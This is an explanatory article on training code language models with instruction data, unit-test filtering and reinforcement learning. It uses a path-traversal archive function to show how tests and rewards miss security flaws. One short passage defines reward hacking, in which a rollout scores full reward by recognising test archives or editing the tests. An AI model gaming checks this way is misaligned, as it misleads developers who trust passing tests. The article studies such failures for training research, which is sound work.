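# Aligning code language models with instruction tuning, test feedback and preference data

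## What a code model is trained to do, and what its users want

A code language model is a neural network that writes computer programs. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short piece such as a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. Autocomplete tools like GitHub Copilot use these models, as do coding agents, which edit files and run commands for a user. Developers first train the model on a large body of public code and text, which gives it most of its knowledge of programming. They then train it further to do what users ask, and this later training is mostly what alignment means for code models. It uses three kinds of evidence about what a good answer is: worked examples, the results of running the model's code against tests, and judgments about which of two programs is better.

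### Predicting public code

The first stage, pretraining, has a simple objective. A training program shows the model the beginning of a file and adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. Wang, Zhangzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, write the probability that a model continues a text x with a program y as a product over the program's tokens:

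P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The formula does not depend on whether y fulfills the request in x or whether y runs. If x is "Write a function that unpacks an archive", a function that does so is one of several plausible continuations in public text. Others include the next exercise on a homework sheet and a forum reply asking which language the poster has in mind.

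Codex, the OpenAI model whose descendants went into GitHub Copilot, is an early example of the effect. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained it on 159 GB of Python from public GitHub repositories and had it complete single functions. The model kept writing more functions and statements after the function ended, so they cut its output off at the first line that began something new. When they trained it further on correct standalone functions, the share of test problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 28.8% to 37.7%. Much of that gain presumably came from the form of the examples rather than new knowledge of Python, though the comparison cannot separate the two.

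Developers still account for this problem when they design training. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) warns that instruction-following may not emerge reliably from training dominated by natural documents. The team mixes a small amount of request-and-answer data into the stage before instruction tuning. A recent "base" model may therefore have already seen a fair number of requests, and the stages are less distinct than they were in 2021.

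### Why the bugs come along

Public code contains mistakes, and the prediction objective rewards the model for predicting those too. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, audited The Stack v2, an open training collection of almost 600 million code files, by following each file forward through its version history. About 17% of the files had a newer version, and about 17% of those had received a bug fix, judging by the programmers' change notes. Even the most heavily cleaned edition held 19,944 files whose later versions fix a publicly recorded vulnerability. The change notes are a rough guide, since three of the 20 that Jahanshahi and Mockus checked by hand were not clearly fixes. They also assumed, without testing it, that the flaws carry over into models' output.

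In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) took 16,899 one-statement bugs and their repairs from open-source Java projects, gave small open base models the code leading up to each bug, and sampled five continuations. The models reproduced the buggy line far more often than the repaired one, most often where The Stack v2 contained only the buggy version. Copying therefore explains part of the result, but not all of it, because the buggy line was also more common among the 67% of bug-repair pairs where The Stack v2 seemed to contain neither version. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that these bugs are natural things to write, since a programmer wrote each of them at that spot and it got into the code base. Similarly, *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) found that when models made errors in completing bug-prone code, 44.44% of their bugs were identical to the historical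 one.

Both samples contain only code where programmers had already made mistakes, so they do not give the error rate on ordinary code. However, Al-Kaswan and colleagues also compared the least probable token in each version of a line, and by that measure the models favoured the repair in 77–79% of pairs even where only the bug was in the training data, although other measures flipped towards the bug. The models evidently contain some information about which line is right, which later training can use. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, found that modern models mostly did not copy a vulnerability from a single example in the prompt, though such an example is a much weaker influence than years of public code in the training data.

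It is harder to say how much of the insecurity comes from the data. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 114 papers in *Bridging Generation and Training* and found ten that link vulnerable training code to insecure output. The clearest causal result among them concerns malicious examples that researchers planted. For vulnerabilities that nobody planted, the evidence is mostly that the same patterns appear in both the data and the output.

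### The usual order of training

Instruction tuning follows pretraining and is supervised training on requests paired with good answers. The model is still trained to predict the next token. Other models write much of this data. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes 1.2 million reasoning traces that DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated to train NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano. For coding agents, the answer can be a whole working session. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes recordings of edits, tool calls and test outcomes, which are meant to teach the model to edit, run and test code in a loop.

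Reinforcement learning comes next, and it needs no reference answer. The model attempts a task, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, including any tool calls, and the *reward* is the number assigned to it. For code, the reward usually comes from *unit tests*, small programs that each run the code on a fixed input and check the result. *Hidden tests* determine the reward or score but aren't shown to the model, which makes it harder for the model to fit its code to those particular inputs.

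In the competition project, each training step sampled 16 rollouts for each of 64 problems. The training software compiled and ran the 1,024 C++ programs and gave a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. The training set had 2,847 problems, while the Qwen Team trained its model on trillions of tokens between pretraining and instruction tuning.

Tests cannot determine whether an explanation is clear or a design is pleasant to use. For these qualities, developers use preference data, which consists of two answers to the same request and a label marking the better one. The Qwen Team sampled several answers per request, had a judge model compare them in pairs, and used the ranked results in supervised fine-tuning. The order of the training stages also varies. In the competition project, the larger of the two models had already been through reinforcement learning when its supervised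 training began.

### Pass rates

Unit tests are also the standard way to evaluate finished models. Earlier work often scored a program by how closely its text matched a reference solution, but Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often had higher overlap scores than correct ones. They wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

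*Pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt passes. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues drew n attempts per problem (200 in their case), counted the number c that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, all fail. With five attempts of which two pass, pass@1 is 2/5, or 0.4. For pass@2, three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, which gives 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. Chen and colleagues show that the estimate is biased if we instead treat 0.4 as the true success rate and compute 1 − 0.6², which gives 0.64.

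Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Benefiting from the higher rate requires picking out the program that works, which in practice means having the tests. A user who takes the first answer gets the one-attempt rate, called pass@1. Scores on HumanEval have since passed 95%, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).

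### A function that passes its tests

Suppose a developer runs a website where people upload archives, such as zip files. The developer asks a model: "Write a function that unpacks the uploaded archive into the given folder." The model answers with this, in pseudocode:

```
function unpack(archive, folder):
    for each file in archive:
        target = join(folder, file.name)
        create any missing parent folders of target
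        write file.content to target
```

Three functional tests come with the task. Each starts with an empty folder called "out".

```
test 1: the archive holds "notes.txt" with the text "hello"
        unpack(archive, "out")
        check that out/notes.txt contains "hello"

test 2: the archive holds "img/logo.png"
        unpack(archive, "out")
        check that out/img/logo.png has the same bytes

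test 3: the archive holds no files
        unpack(archive, "out")
        check that "out" is still empty
```

The function passes all three and handles ordinary archives correctly, but its third line is unsafe. Whoever builds an archive chooses the file names inside it. Suppose the folder is `/srv/uploads/42` and an archive contains a file named `../../app/settings.py`. In a path, `..` means "one folder up", so the joined path leads to `/srv/app/settings.py`, and the function overwrites part of the website's own program. If the server later runs that file, it runs the uploader's code.

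This flaw is called path traversal and is listed as CWE-22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard catalogue of software vulnerability types. The basic repair is a short check that finds the target's actual location and refuses to write unless it is inside the folder. None of the three tests distinguishes the repaired function from the original. As He and colleagues point out, vulnerable code can still compile and execute correctly.

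### From the wish to the reward

Between what the developer wants and the number that trains the model there are three steps, and the archive function loses something at each.

The developer wants the uploaded files put in the folder and the rest of the server left alone, but writes down only the first requirement because the second seems too obvious to state. The phrase "into the given folder" arguably implies the second, since a file that lands elsewhere has not gone into the folder, but the reader has to infer this.

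The tests then stand in for the request, and they cover only three inputs, all harmless archives. Generating tests automatically does not necessarily help. For part of its training, the Qwen Team had models propose unit tests and kept those on which independently generated solutions agreed most. If a proposed test feeds in the crafted archive and requires the code to reject it, but most solutions lack the path check, most will fail and the test is likely to be discarded. This concern applies to the ordinary tasks, since the Qwen Team also trained on tasks about vulnerability-prone code, where it checked security as well as function. Tests can also require something the request never mentioned, such as a particular error message. The Qwen Team ran a separate agent over its repository tasks to remove ambiguous tasks and misaligned tests.

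Last, the reward turns the test results into one number. The safe and the unsafe function both get 1, so training doesn't favor the safe one. It can even favor the unsafe one. Suppose one rollout includes a path check with a small error that makes it reject files in subfolders. That rollout fails test 2 and gets 0, while the rollout with no check gets 1. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) see this as a general difficulty, because correctness, security, efficiency and readability compete with one another and a single number captures them badly.

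### Four properties of a good result

A developer who accepts the model's work is relying on four separate things.

The code should work, but tests only partly measure whether it does. Wang and colleagues overstate what tests show when they write that programs which pass unit tests "can be deemed functionally correct". A version of `unpack` that cut off every file after the first megabyte would pass all three tests, because the test files are tiny.

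The code should also be secure, meaning that hostile input cannot make it do harm. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) defines quality code as both functionally correct and resistant to vulnerabilities. The archive function is functionally correct but vulnerable.

A rollout could also earn a reward of 1 without doing the intended task, either by recognising the three test archives and writing out the expected files or by editing the tests. This is called reward hacking. It is a different fault from insecurity, because the model that wrote the vulnerable `unpack` was attempting the task.

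Finally, the request should be one that the model ought to carry out. Suppose a user asks for the crafted archive itself, plus a script that uploads it to a named company's website. The program might work perfectly, pass every functional test, have no vulnerability of its own and come from an honest attempt. A security tester hired by the company needs the same program, so the code alone does not settle whether the model should write it.

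## Instruction tuning on code

Instruction tuning uses the same next-token objective as pretraining but applies it to a far smaller collection of requests and example answers. This objective does not measure whether an answer works or is secure, so what the model learns depends heavily on the examples. Much of the research since 2023 has been about where to get these examples.

### The loss

For a request x and an example answer with the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training lowers the following number, called the loss:

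L(θ) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, which determine all the probabilities. The bracket is the logarithm of the product that Wang and colleagues use for the probability of a program, and the minus sign means a lower loss is better. The model reads the request, but the training software leaves the request's tokens out of the sum, a step engineers call masking. Without masking, part of the training would teach the model to write requests.

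A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Suppose the example answers include the archive function from the previous section, which has no path check. After computing the target path, the example goes on to "create any missing parent folders". Suppose also that at this point the model gives `if`, which would begin a safety check, a probability of 0.7 and `create` only 0.2. The token `create` then adds 1.6 to the loss, and the update makes `create` more likely here and `if` less likely, so the model becomes slightly less likely to write the check.

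Instruction tuning also steers the model away from correct programs that differ from the example. If the example sorts a list with a hand-written loop and the model would have called the built-in sort, the update makes the loop more likely. Such accidental choices presumably cancel out over many varied examples, while habits that most examples share remain. A missing check is therefore more harmful if nearly every example lacks it.

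### The data sets of 2023 and 2024

Human annotators can write the examples, but this is expensive. A cheaper source is public code, where many functions already have a comment describing them. In *Magicoder*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small version of Meta's open model Code Llama on 75,000 pairs of comments and functions. They scored it on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with about 80 times as many tests. The pass rate stayed at 34.1%, and on similar problems in six other programming languages it fell from 29.6% to 24.1%. They suspect that comments and functions in public code often do not match well enough. The pairs closely resembled the benchmark problems, so a similar format was evidently not enough to improve the results.

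Most developers turned to stronger models for their data. An early set, Code Alpaca, held 20,000 requests that ChatGPT generated from just 21 starting tasks, and many of these were easy. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WizardCoder*, made them harder with a method called Evol-Instruct. They gave GPT-3.5 a request and asked it to raise the difficulty "a bit" in one of five ways:

- add a constraint, in about ten words
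- replace a common requirement with a rarer one
- require more steps of reasoning
- include a piece of faulty code as a distraction
- demand better use of time or memory (only occasionally)

GPT-3.5 then wrote the answer too. Here is an invented example of two rounds and the resulting answer, in pseudocode:

```
start:    Return the largest number in a list.
round 1:  Return the second-largest distinct number in a list,
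          or nothing if there is none.
round 2:  Do the same in a single pass, without sorting the list.
```

function second_largest(numbers):
    best = nothing
    second = nothing
    for each n in numbers:
        if best is nothing or n > best:
            second = best
            best = n
        else if n < best and (second is nothing or n > second):
            second = n
    return second
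```

The method did not involve running the answers. If GPT-3.5 had omitted the condition `n < best`, the function would have returned 5 for the list 5, 5, 3, and the pair would still have gone into the training set.

Luo and colleagues merged each round with the earlier ones and stopped after three rounds, when the score on a separate set of problems fell. Training on the final set of about 78,000 examples raised StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, from 33.6% to 57.3% on HumanEval. To test whether difficulty or quantity was responsible, they also trained on each round alone with roughly equal numbers of examples. The model scored 45.7% after training on the original requests, 56.1% after the first round alone, and between 51.2% and 54.3% after each later round alone. One round of added difficulty thus accounts for most of the gain, although merging the rounds gave the best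 result. The evolved requests also came with newly written answers, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

Evol-Instruct can only elaborate on the requests it starts with. In the Magicoder project, Wei and colleagues tried to get more variety by starting from real code. Their method, OSS-Instruct, takes 1 to 15 consecutive lines from a public file and asks ChatGPT to invent a problem inspired by them, along with a solution. One fragment was a single shell command that ran a script called `makeErrorFile.py` on a test data set. ChatGPT turned it into the request "Create a Python program that generates an error file based on a given dataset", and answered with a program that reads the data set, collects the error lines and writes them to a new file. The fragment only has to suggest a subject, so it doesn't need to be complete or even correct.

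With 75,000 of these examples, the model that had gained nothing from commented functions rose from 34.1% to 55.5% on HumanEval+. Wei and colleagues knowingly left some incomplete solutions in the data because they thought a model could still learn from them. They repeated the experiment with 20,000 examples from a weaker teacher, the open model Mixtral, which solves 39.6% of the problems itself. The student again reached 55.5%, so it cannot have improved just by copying the teacher's skill. Wei and colleagues think the training brings out abilities the model already has from pretraining.

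*OctoPack* (2023) needs no teacher model because it uses requests that programmers have already written. It takes them from commits, which are saved changes to a shared project, each with a short message saying what the change does. For example, the message might be "Skip empty lines when reading the config file". The request is this message with the old function, and the answer is the function with one added condition.

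Commit messages, which OctoPack uses as instructions, are uneven in quality and need heavy filtering. In *SelfCodeAlign*, Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024) trained the open model CodeQwen1.5-7B on the OctoPack data, and its HumanEval+ score rose from 45.7% to 50.6%. On a benchmark of edits to existing files, its score for fixing bugs rose from 34.7% to 36.9%, but its score for adding features fell from 45.6% to 40.6%. The same model scored 61.6% on HumanEval+ when trained on 74,000 examples from OSS-Instruct, and 59.1% when trained on as many from an open reproduction of Evol-Instruct. The synthetic data, which consists mostly of short functions, was clearly better for writing them.

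### Larger sets and recorded sessions

These early sets were small by later standards. In *OpenCodeInstruct*, Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues (2025) published five million Python examples, over ten times as many as the largest earlier public set. They started from 1.43 million requests made with OSS-Instruct and 25,443 problems from programming contests and practice sites. A model then either altered one request, as in Evol-Instruct, or wrote new ones using several as examples. This produced almost nine million requests, of which they kept about five million after removing overlaps with benchmarks and requests that contained Python code. The requests containing code were mostly noisy repair and rewriting tasks, but without them a model trained on the set would learn little about working on existing code.

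Each example also comes with evidence about its quality. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the model that wrote the answers, also wrote ten tests for each answer and graded each answer on whether it met the requirements, used correct logic and handled unusual inputs. Ahmad and colleagues ran the tests and published the examples, including those that failed, with their test results and grades. Developers can filter the examples by their own criteria or use the tests for reinforcement learning.

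The gains were uneven. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the full set scored 84.1% on HumanEval+, the same as the version instruction-tuned by Qwen's developers. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, it scored 39.7%, compared with 32.3% for the developers' version. The smallest Llama model, with about a billion parameters, improved greatly on HumanEval+ but hardly at all on LiveCodeBench (4.6% against 4.5%). Ahmad and colleagues suggest that such problems may require a larger model.

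The form of the answers has also changed. Newer datasets include long reasoning before the code, as in the competition project described earlier, or whole agent sessions, as in the Arcee report. *OpenCodeInterpreter* (2024) used an earlier form, dialogues in which the model writes code, receives compiler messages or a user's comments, and revises the code.

Training on these sessions uses the same loss with different masking. The loss usually excludes the tool output as well as the request, because the model will never have to write a compiler message itself. It still includes the commands and edits that the recorded agent produced. If the agent broke a file in step 4 and repaired it in step 9, the new model learns to break the file as well as repair it, unless the developers mask or remove the faulty step.

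### Keeping only the answers that pass

Code has an advantage over most kinds of text, because a computer can run it and reject some of the bad answers before training. The procedure, test-filtered fine-tuning, has five steps:

1. Sample several answers to each request from a model.
2. Run each answer against tests.
3. Discard the answers that fail.
4. Fine-tune the model on what remains, with the ordinary loss.
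5. Optionally, sample again from the improved model and repeat.

*Code Llama* (2023) describes an early use of tests to select training examples. A small Code Llama model wrote the tests, and the first of ten solutions to pass went into the training set, which gave about 14,000 examples. Most of the full training mixture was general assistant data. The resulting 34-billion-parameter model scored 41.5% on HumanEval, below the 48.8% of the model it started from, according to figures that Luo and colleagues collected. It is hard to tell how much the tested examples affected the score.

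SelfCodeAlign uses the filter more thoroughly, and without a stronger teacher model. Wei and colleagues collected 250,000 well-documented Python functions and had the base model name the programming concepts in each. The model then wrote a task based on those concepts, several answers to it, and tests for each answer. The researchers ran each answer against its tests in an isolated environment and added one randomly chosen passing answer per task to the training set.

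One of the paper's examples starts from a function that splits a line at the first space. From this function, the model derived concepts such as "string delimiting" and a request to split a string into non-empty pieces at a given delimiter, without using the built-in `split()`, and to raise an error if the string or the delimiter is empty. The answer goes through the string one character at a time and starts a new piece whenever the character equals the delimiter. One test splits "apple#banana#cherry#date" at "#", and the other two supply an empty string and an empty delimiter.

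CodeQwen1.5-7B's score on HumanEval+ rose from 45.7% to 67.1% after the model was trained on 74,000 filtered examples it had generated itself. Training it instead on answers to the same requests from the much stronger GPT-4o raised the score to 65.9%, but Wei and colleagues took only one GPT-4o answer per request and did not filter the answers. In a smaller run, generating the data took seven hours on four graphics processors, and fine-tuning took 30 minutes. Nearly all the time is spent generating answers, most of which are filtered out.

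This procedure is already close to reinforcement learning. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the policy writes answer y, and let the reward r(y) be 1 if y passes and 0 if it fails. The policy's expected reward is the sum of π(y | x) · r(y) over all possible answers. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest, and for the expected reward it is:

∇ Σ π(y | x) r(y) = Σ π(y | x) r(y) ∇ log π(y | x)

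The right-hand side is an average over answers sampled from the policy. A passing answer contributes the direction that makes it more likely, and a failing answer contributes zero. Fine-tuning on all the passing answers takes its first step in the direction of this average. Later steps diverge from it because the saved answers come from the old version of the model, which is the reason for step 5. Wei and colleagues ran only one round. They also kept one answer per request, so a request that the model gets right nine times in ten counts no more than one it gets right once in ten.

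### How much the filter helps

Two projects have each compared filtered and unfiltered datasets of equal size. Wei and colleagues trained CodeQwen1.5-7B on 15,600 examples, and Ahmad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 500,000. Both comparisons use pass rates on HumanEval+.

| Answers used for training | Wei and colleagues | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Only answers that failed | 57.9% | 75.3% |
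| Random answers | 61.6% | 77.8% |
| Only answers that passed | 65.2% | 78.4% |
| Only answers with the top grade from a judge model | not tried | 80.5% |

Training on passing answers gave better results than training on random ones in both experiments, and training on failing answers gave the worst. In the smaller experiment, keeping only passing answers raised the score by 3.6 points, or about six of the 164 problems. Adding more unfiltered data did not make up the difference, since 27,700 random answers gave the same 61.6% as 15,600. In the larger experiment the gain was 0.6 points, or one problem, which could be due to chance variation between training runs.

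The filter probably did less for Ahmad and colleagues for two reasons. Of their random examples, 72% already passed, compared with 24% in the other experiment, so there was less to remove. They also had only one answer per request, so they lost the request when that answer failed, whereas Wei and colleagues could often keep another answer. Ahmad and colleagues stress this second reason because some of the lost requests had good answers that failed because of bad tests.

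Perhaps the most surprising result is the 57.9% that CodeQwen scored after training on answers that had failed their tests. It scored 45.7% before any of this training, so the failed answers produced over half of the gain that passing answers did. Some of the failed answers were probably correct, and others were mostly right with one error. They would also have taught the model to stay on the task and finish the function. This fits the Magicoder result with the weak teacher. Correct examples help, but for these base models much of the benefit of instruction tuning came from something other than correctness.

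Neither comparison measures security. The unsafe archive function would pass its tests and stay in the filtered set, so projects such as SafeCoder and Secure-Instruct also choose training examples for security. Fine-tuning on deliberately insecure answers can affect a model's behaviour outside programming.

### When one model writes both the answer and the tests

The splitting function above passes its three tests, but it is wrong. It compares one character at a time with the whole delimiter, so a delimiter of two characters never matches, and splitting "a::b" at "::" returns an empty list. The two tests for empty inputs check the wording of the error message if an error occurs, but they do not fail if no error occurs, so a function without any input check would pass them.

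Another example in the same appendix is worse, because the tests would reject a correct answer. The request is to count the non-overlapping occurrences of one string in another, but it gives the count for "aba" in "abababa" as three, when the correct count is two. The model's function counts overlapping copies, which gives three, and its test expects three. The model made the same mistake in the request, the answer and the test, so running the code only confirms that they agree with each other.

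Wei and colleagues acknowledge that generated tests can be wrong. Ahmad and colleagues found that most of their answers passed either all ten tests or none. They attribute the many perfect scores to the model's tendency to agree with itself, and the many zeros to faulty tests and to programs that failed to run properly, for instance because they took too long. In their experiment, the model that wrote the answers also judged them, and it graded most of them highly. The answers it selected nevertheless gave the best results in the table, so a biased check can still be useful for ranking examples.

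### What happens to the failures

Filtering also skews the data towards what the model can already do. A request supplies one training example if any of the model's sampled answers pass, and is dropped if none do. Of the 27,700 requests in the SelfCodeAlign comparison, only 15,600 had a passing answer to train on. The dropped requests presumably include the hardest ones, along with those whose tests were faulty. Another round of sampling may recover some of them, but only if the model has improved enough to solve them at least once.

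A related weakness is that the loss trains the model to predict each token of a good answer from the preceding tokens of that same answer. The model is never trained to continue from its own mistakes, though in use it has to continue from whatever it has just written. Recorded sessions with repairs help, but the mistakes in them are usually those of the model that made the recording.

About three quarters of CodeQwen's sampled answers failed their tests, and the filter discarded them all, although each showed something that this particular model gets wrong. Wei and colleagues suggest using such answers in reinforcement learning to steer the model away from incorrect code.

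## Reinforcement learning from test results

Reinforcement learning uses the failing programs that a filter would discard, training the model to make them less likely. Each training step samples new programs from the current model, so it corrects mistakes the model still makes.

### One training step

A step has five parts:

1. The software takes a batch of problems and samples several programs for each from the policy.
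2. It runs every program against the problem's tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the program can touch and how long it can run.
3. It turns the test results into a reward, for instance 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise.
4. It computes each program's advantage, which is how much better the program scored than some expected level.
5. It adjusts the parameters to make programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

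Jiang, Dong and colleagues (*CODERL+*, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on 27,000 problems, with eight programs per problem and at most 1,000 steps. The sandbox is necessary because a model in training writes many programs that loop forever and may write some that delete files. A program that runs out of time counts as a failure.

The adjustment builds on the gradient from the previous section, an average of r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) over sampled answers, to which failures contribute nothing. Subtracting a fixed number b, called a baseline, from every reward changes this. If b is 0.25, a pass counts as +0.75 and a failure as −0.25, so the update pushes failing programs down. The average direction stays the same, because the term that b adds is zero:

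Σ π(y | x) · b · ∇ log π(y | x) = b · ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b · ∇ 1 = 0

However, a well-chosen baseline makes the estimate from a few samples less noisy. The reward minus the baseline is the simplest form of the advantage, A.

### Clipping and the penalty for drifting

Sampling is slow, so developers often make several adjustments from one batch of programs. After the first adjustment, the programs come from a slightly outdated policy, and their advantages become a less reliable guide the further the new policy moves. The usual objective therefore limits how much each token's probability can gain from one batch. It uses the ratio of the token's new probability to its probability when the software sampled it:

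ρₜ = π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_old(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Training then raises this quantity, averaged over the tokens of all the sampled programs:

min( ρₜ · Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) sets ε to 0.2. For a token sampled with a probability of 0.5, the objective then favours raising the probability to 0.6 but no further if the advantage is positive, and lowering it to 0.4 but no further if the advantage is negative. The minimum in the formula ensures that a probability that has moved the wrong way can still move back.

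The last term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, π_ref, which is usually the instruction-tuned one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A simple estimate for one sampled token is log π − log π_ref. If the policy now gives the token a probability of 0.9 and the starting model gave it 0.3, the estimate is 1.1. Kumar and colleagues set β to 0.05, which would make the penalty 0.055.

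Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) explain in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that without the penalty, a model can start producing gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward. Gibberish rarely passes unit tests, so for code the penalty is probably more useful for preserving skills that the tests do not measure, such as choosing readable names. But it preserves bad habits just as well, so if the starting model usually leaves out the path check, the penalty makes it harder for the model to learn to include one.

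### PPO and GRPO

The two main methods differ in how they estimate the expected reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a critic, a second neural network that predicts the final reward from the request and the program so far. In its simplest form, the advantage of a token is the actual reward minus the critic's prediction just before that token. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) applied PPO to code.

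Suppose the model writes the function `second_largest` from the previous section without the condition `n < best`, and the critic predicts 0.7 until the faulty line and 0.1 afterwards. The program fails and gets a reward of 0, so the tokens before the mistake have an advantage of −0.7 and those after it have −0.1. A good critic thus reduces the penalty on code that follows a mistake, but training still penalizes the correct code before it.

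Wang and colleagues point out that the critic is often about as large as the policy, so it needs a lot of extra memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because the reward arrives only at the last token but the critic has to make a prediction at every token.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples a group of programs for the same problem and compares each one's reward R with the rest:

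A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The method gives every token in a program the same advantage, so it cannot distinguish faulty lines from correct ones. It also needs several rollouts per problem.

In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, GRPO raised the Qwen model's average over three code benchmarks from 57.8% to 60.9%, while PPO lowered it to 54.3%. Kumar and colleagues found a smaller difference with a DeepSeek model, which scored 78.6% on HumanEval before training, 79.0% after GRPO and 78.0% after PPO. Jiang and colleagues ran every algorithm with the settings they used for their own method, so PPO might have done better with different settings. GRPO also needs fewer computing resources, which is a firmer reason to prefer it than these scores.

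### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for a problem and two of them pass. With rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each pass gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58, so the eight normalized rewards sum to zero before rounding.

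| Rollouts that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none pass | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none fail |

A rare success or a rare failure has a large effect on the update. If all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often when problems are too easy or too hard for the model. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, all eight rollouts fail 92% of the time, compared with 10% if it solves the problem once in four attempts. Developers therefore try to choose problems that the current model solves only some of the time. Kumar and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, which would make the advantages in the example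 +0.75 and −0.25.

Suppose the problem is the archive function and both passing programs are the unsafe version. They get the full reward of 1, and all their tokens get +1.73, including those in the line that joins the path without checking it. If one of the six failures is the version whose faulty path check rejects subfolders, all its tokens get −0.58, including those in the check.

But the function is simple enough that a capable model would often pass the tests with all eight rollouts. If all eight were unsafe, the model would learn nothing from the group, and the flaw would remain as common as before.

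### Three ways to score a program

An all-or-nothing reward gives 1 for passing every test and 0 for anything less. A fractional reward is the share of tests that pass. A graded reward also distinguishes between kinds of failure, and the most common version uses +1 for a full pass, −0.3 for a wrong result, −0.6 for an error while running and −1 for a program that does not compile. For the three tests of the archive function, the rewards come out as follows:

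| Version of `unpack` | All-or-nothing | Fractional | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No path check | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Correct path check | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Path check that wrongly skips subfolders | 0 | 0.67 | −0.3 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0.33 | −0.3 |
| Crashes on every archive | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Does not compile | 0 | 0 | −1 |

None of the three designs distinguishes the safe function from the unsafe one, because they all use the same test results. A fractional reward gives partial credit to the faulty path check, which is close to correct. It also gives a third of the full reward to a function that does nothing, because the third test only checks that an empty archive leaves the folder empty.

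The main argument for fractional and graded rewards is that the model can still learn from a group in which no program passes. GRPO complicates this argument because it divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards. Suppose seven rollouts crash and get −0.6, while the eighth runs but does nothing and gets −0.3. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct program among seven failures. On a hard problem, the model could spend many updates learning to write programs that run without crashing but do nothing useful.

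Masud and colleagues recommend basing the reward on running the code wherever possible, and using other signals, such as similarity to a reference solution or a trained reward model's score, only as supplements. Recent projects differ in how they use the test results. Jiang and colleagues use an all-or-nothing reward, as does the competition project described earlier. Kumar and colleagues use the share of tests passed, but set the reward to zero if the program breaks structural rules that a model derived from a reference solution.

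### CodeRL, PPOCoder, RLTF and StepCoder

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers tried many of these ideas on models far weaker than today's. *CodeRL* (2022) introduced the four graded reward values above to train CodeT5, a model with 770 million parameters. The problems came from APPS, which contains 10,000 programming problems, half of them for testing. The baseline was the reward for the program the model writes when it always picks the most probable token. A smaller critic network learned to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have, and its predictions set each token's weight in the update.

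Reinforcement learning raised the share of test problems that CodeT5 solved at the first attempt only from 2.00% to 2.20%, a difference of about ten problems. Every part of the method was necessary for this gain. The score was 1.36% without the baseline, 1.62% without the critic, and 1.64% without a supervised loss alongside the reinforcement learning, all below the original 2.00%. The paper's main result, 2.69%, came from a setup that could also refine and repair programs after a first attempt.

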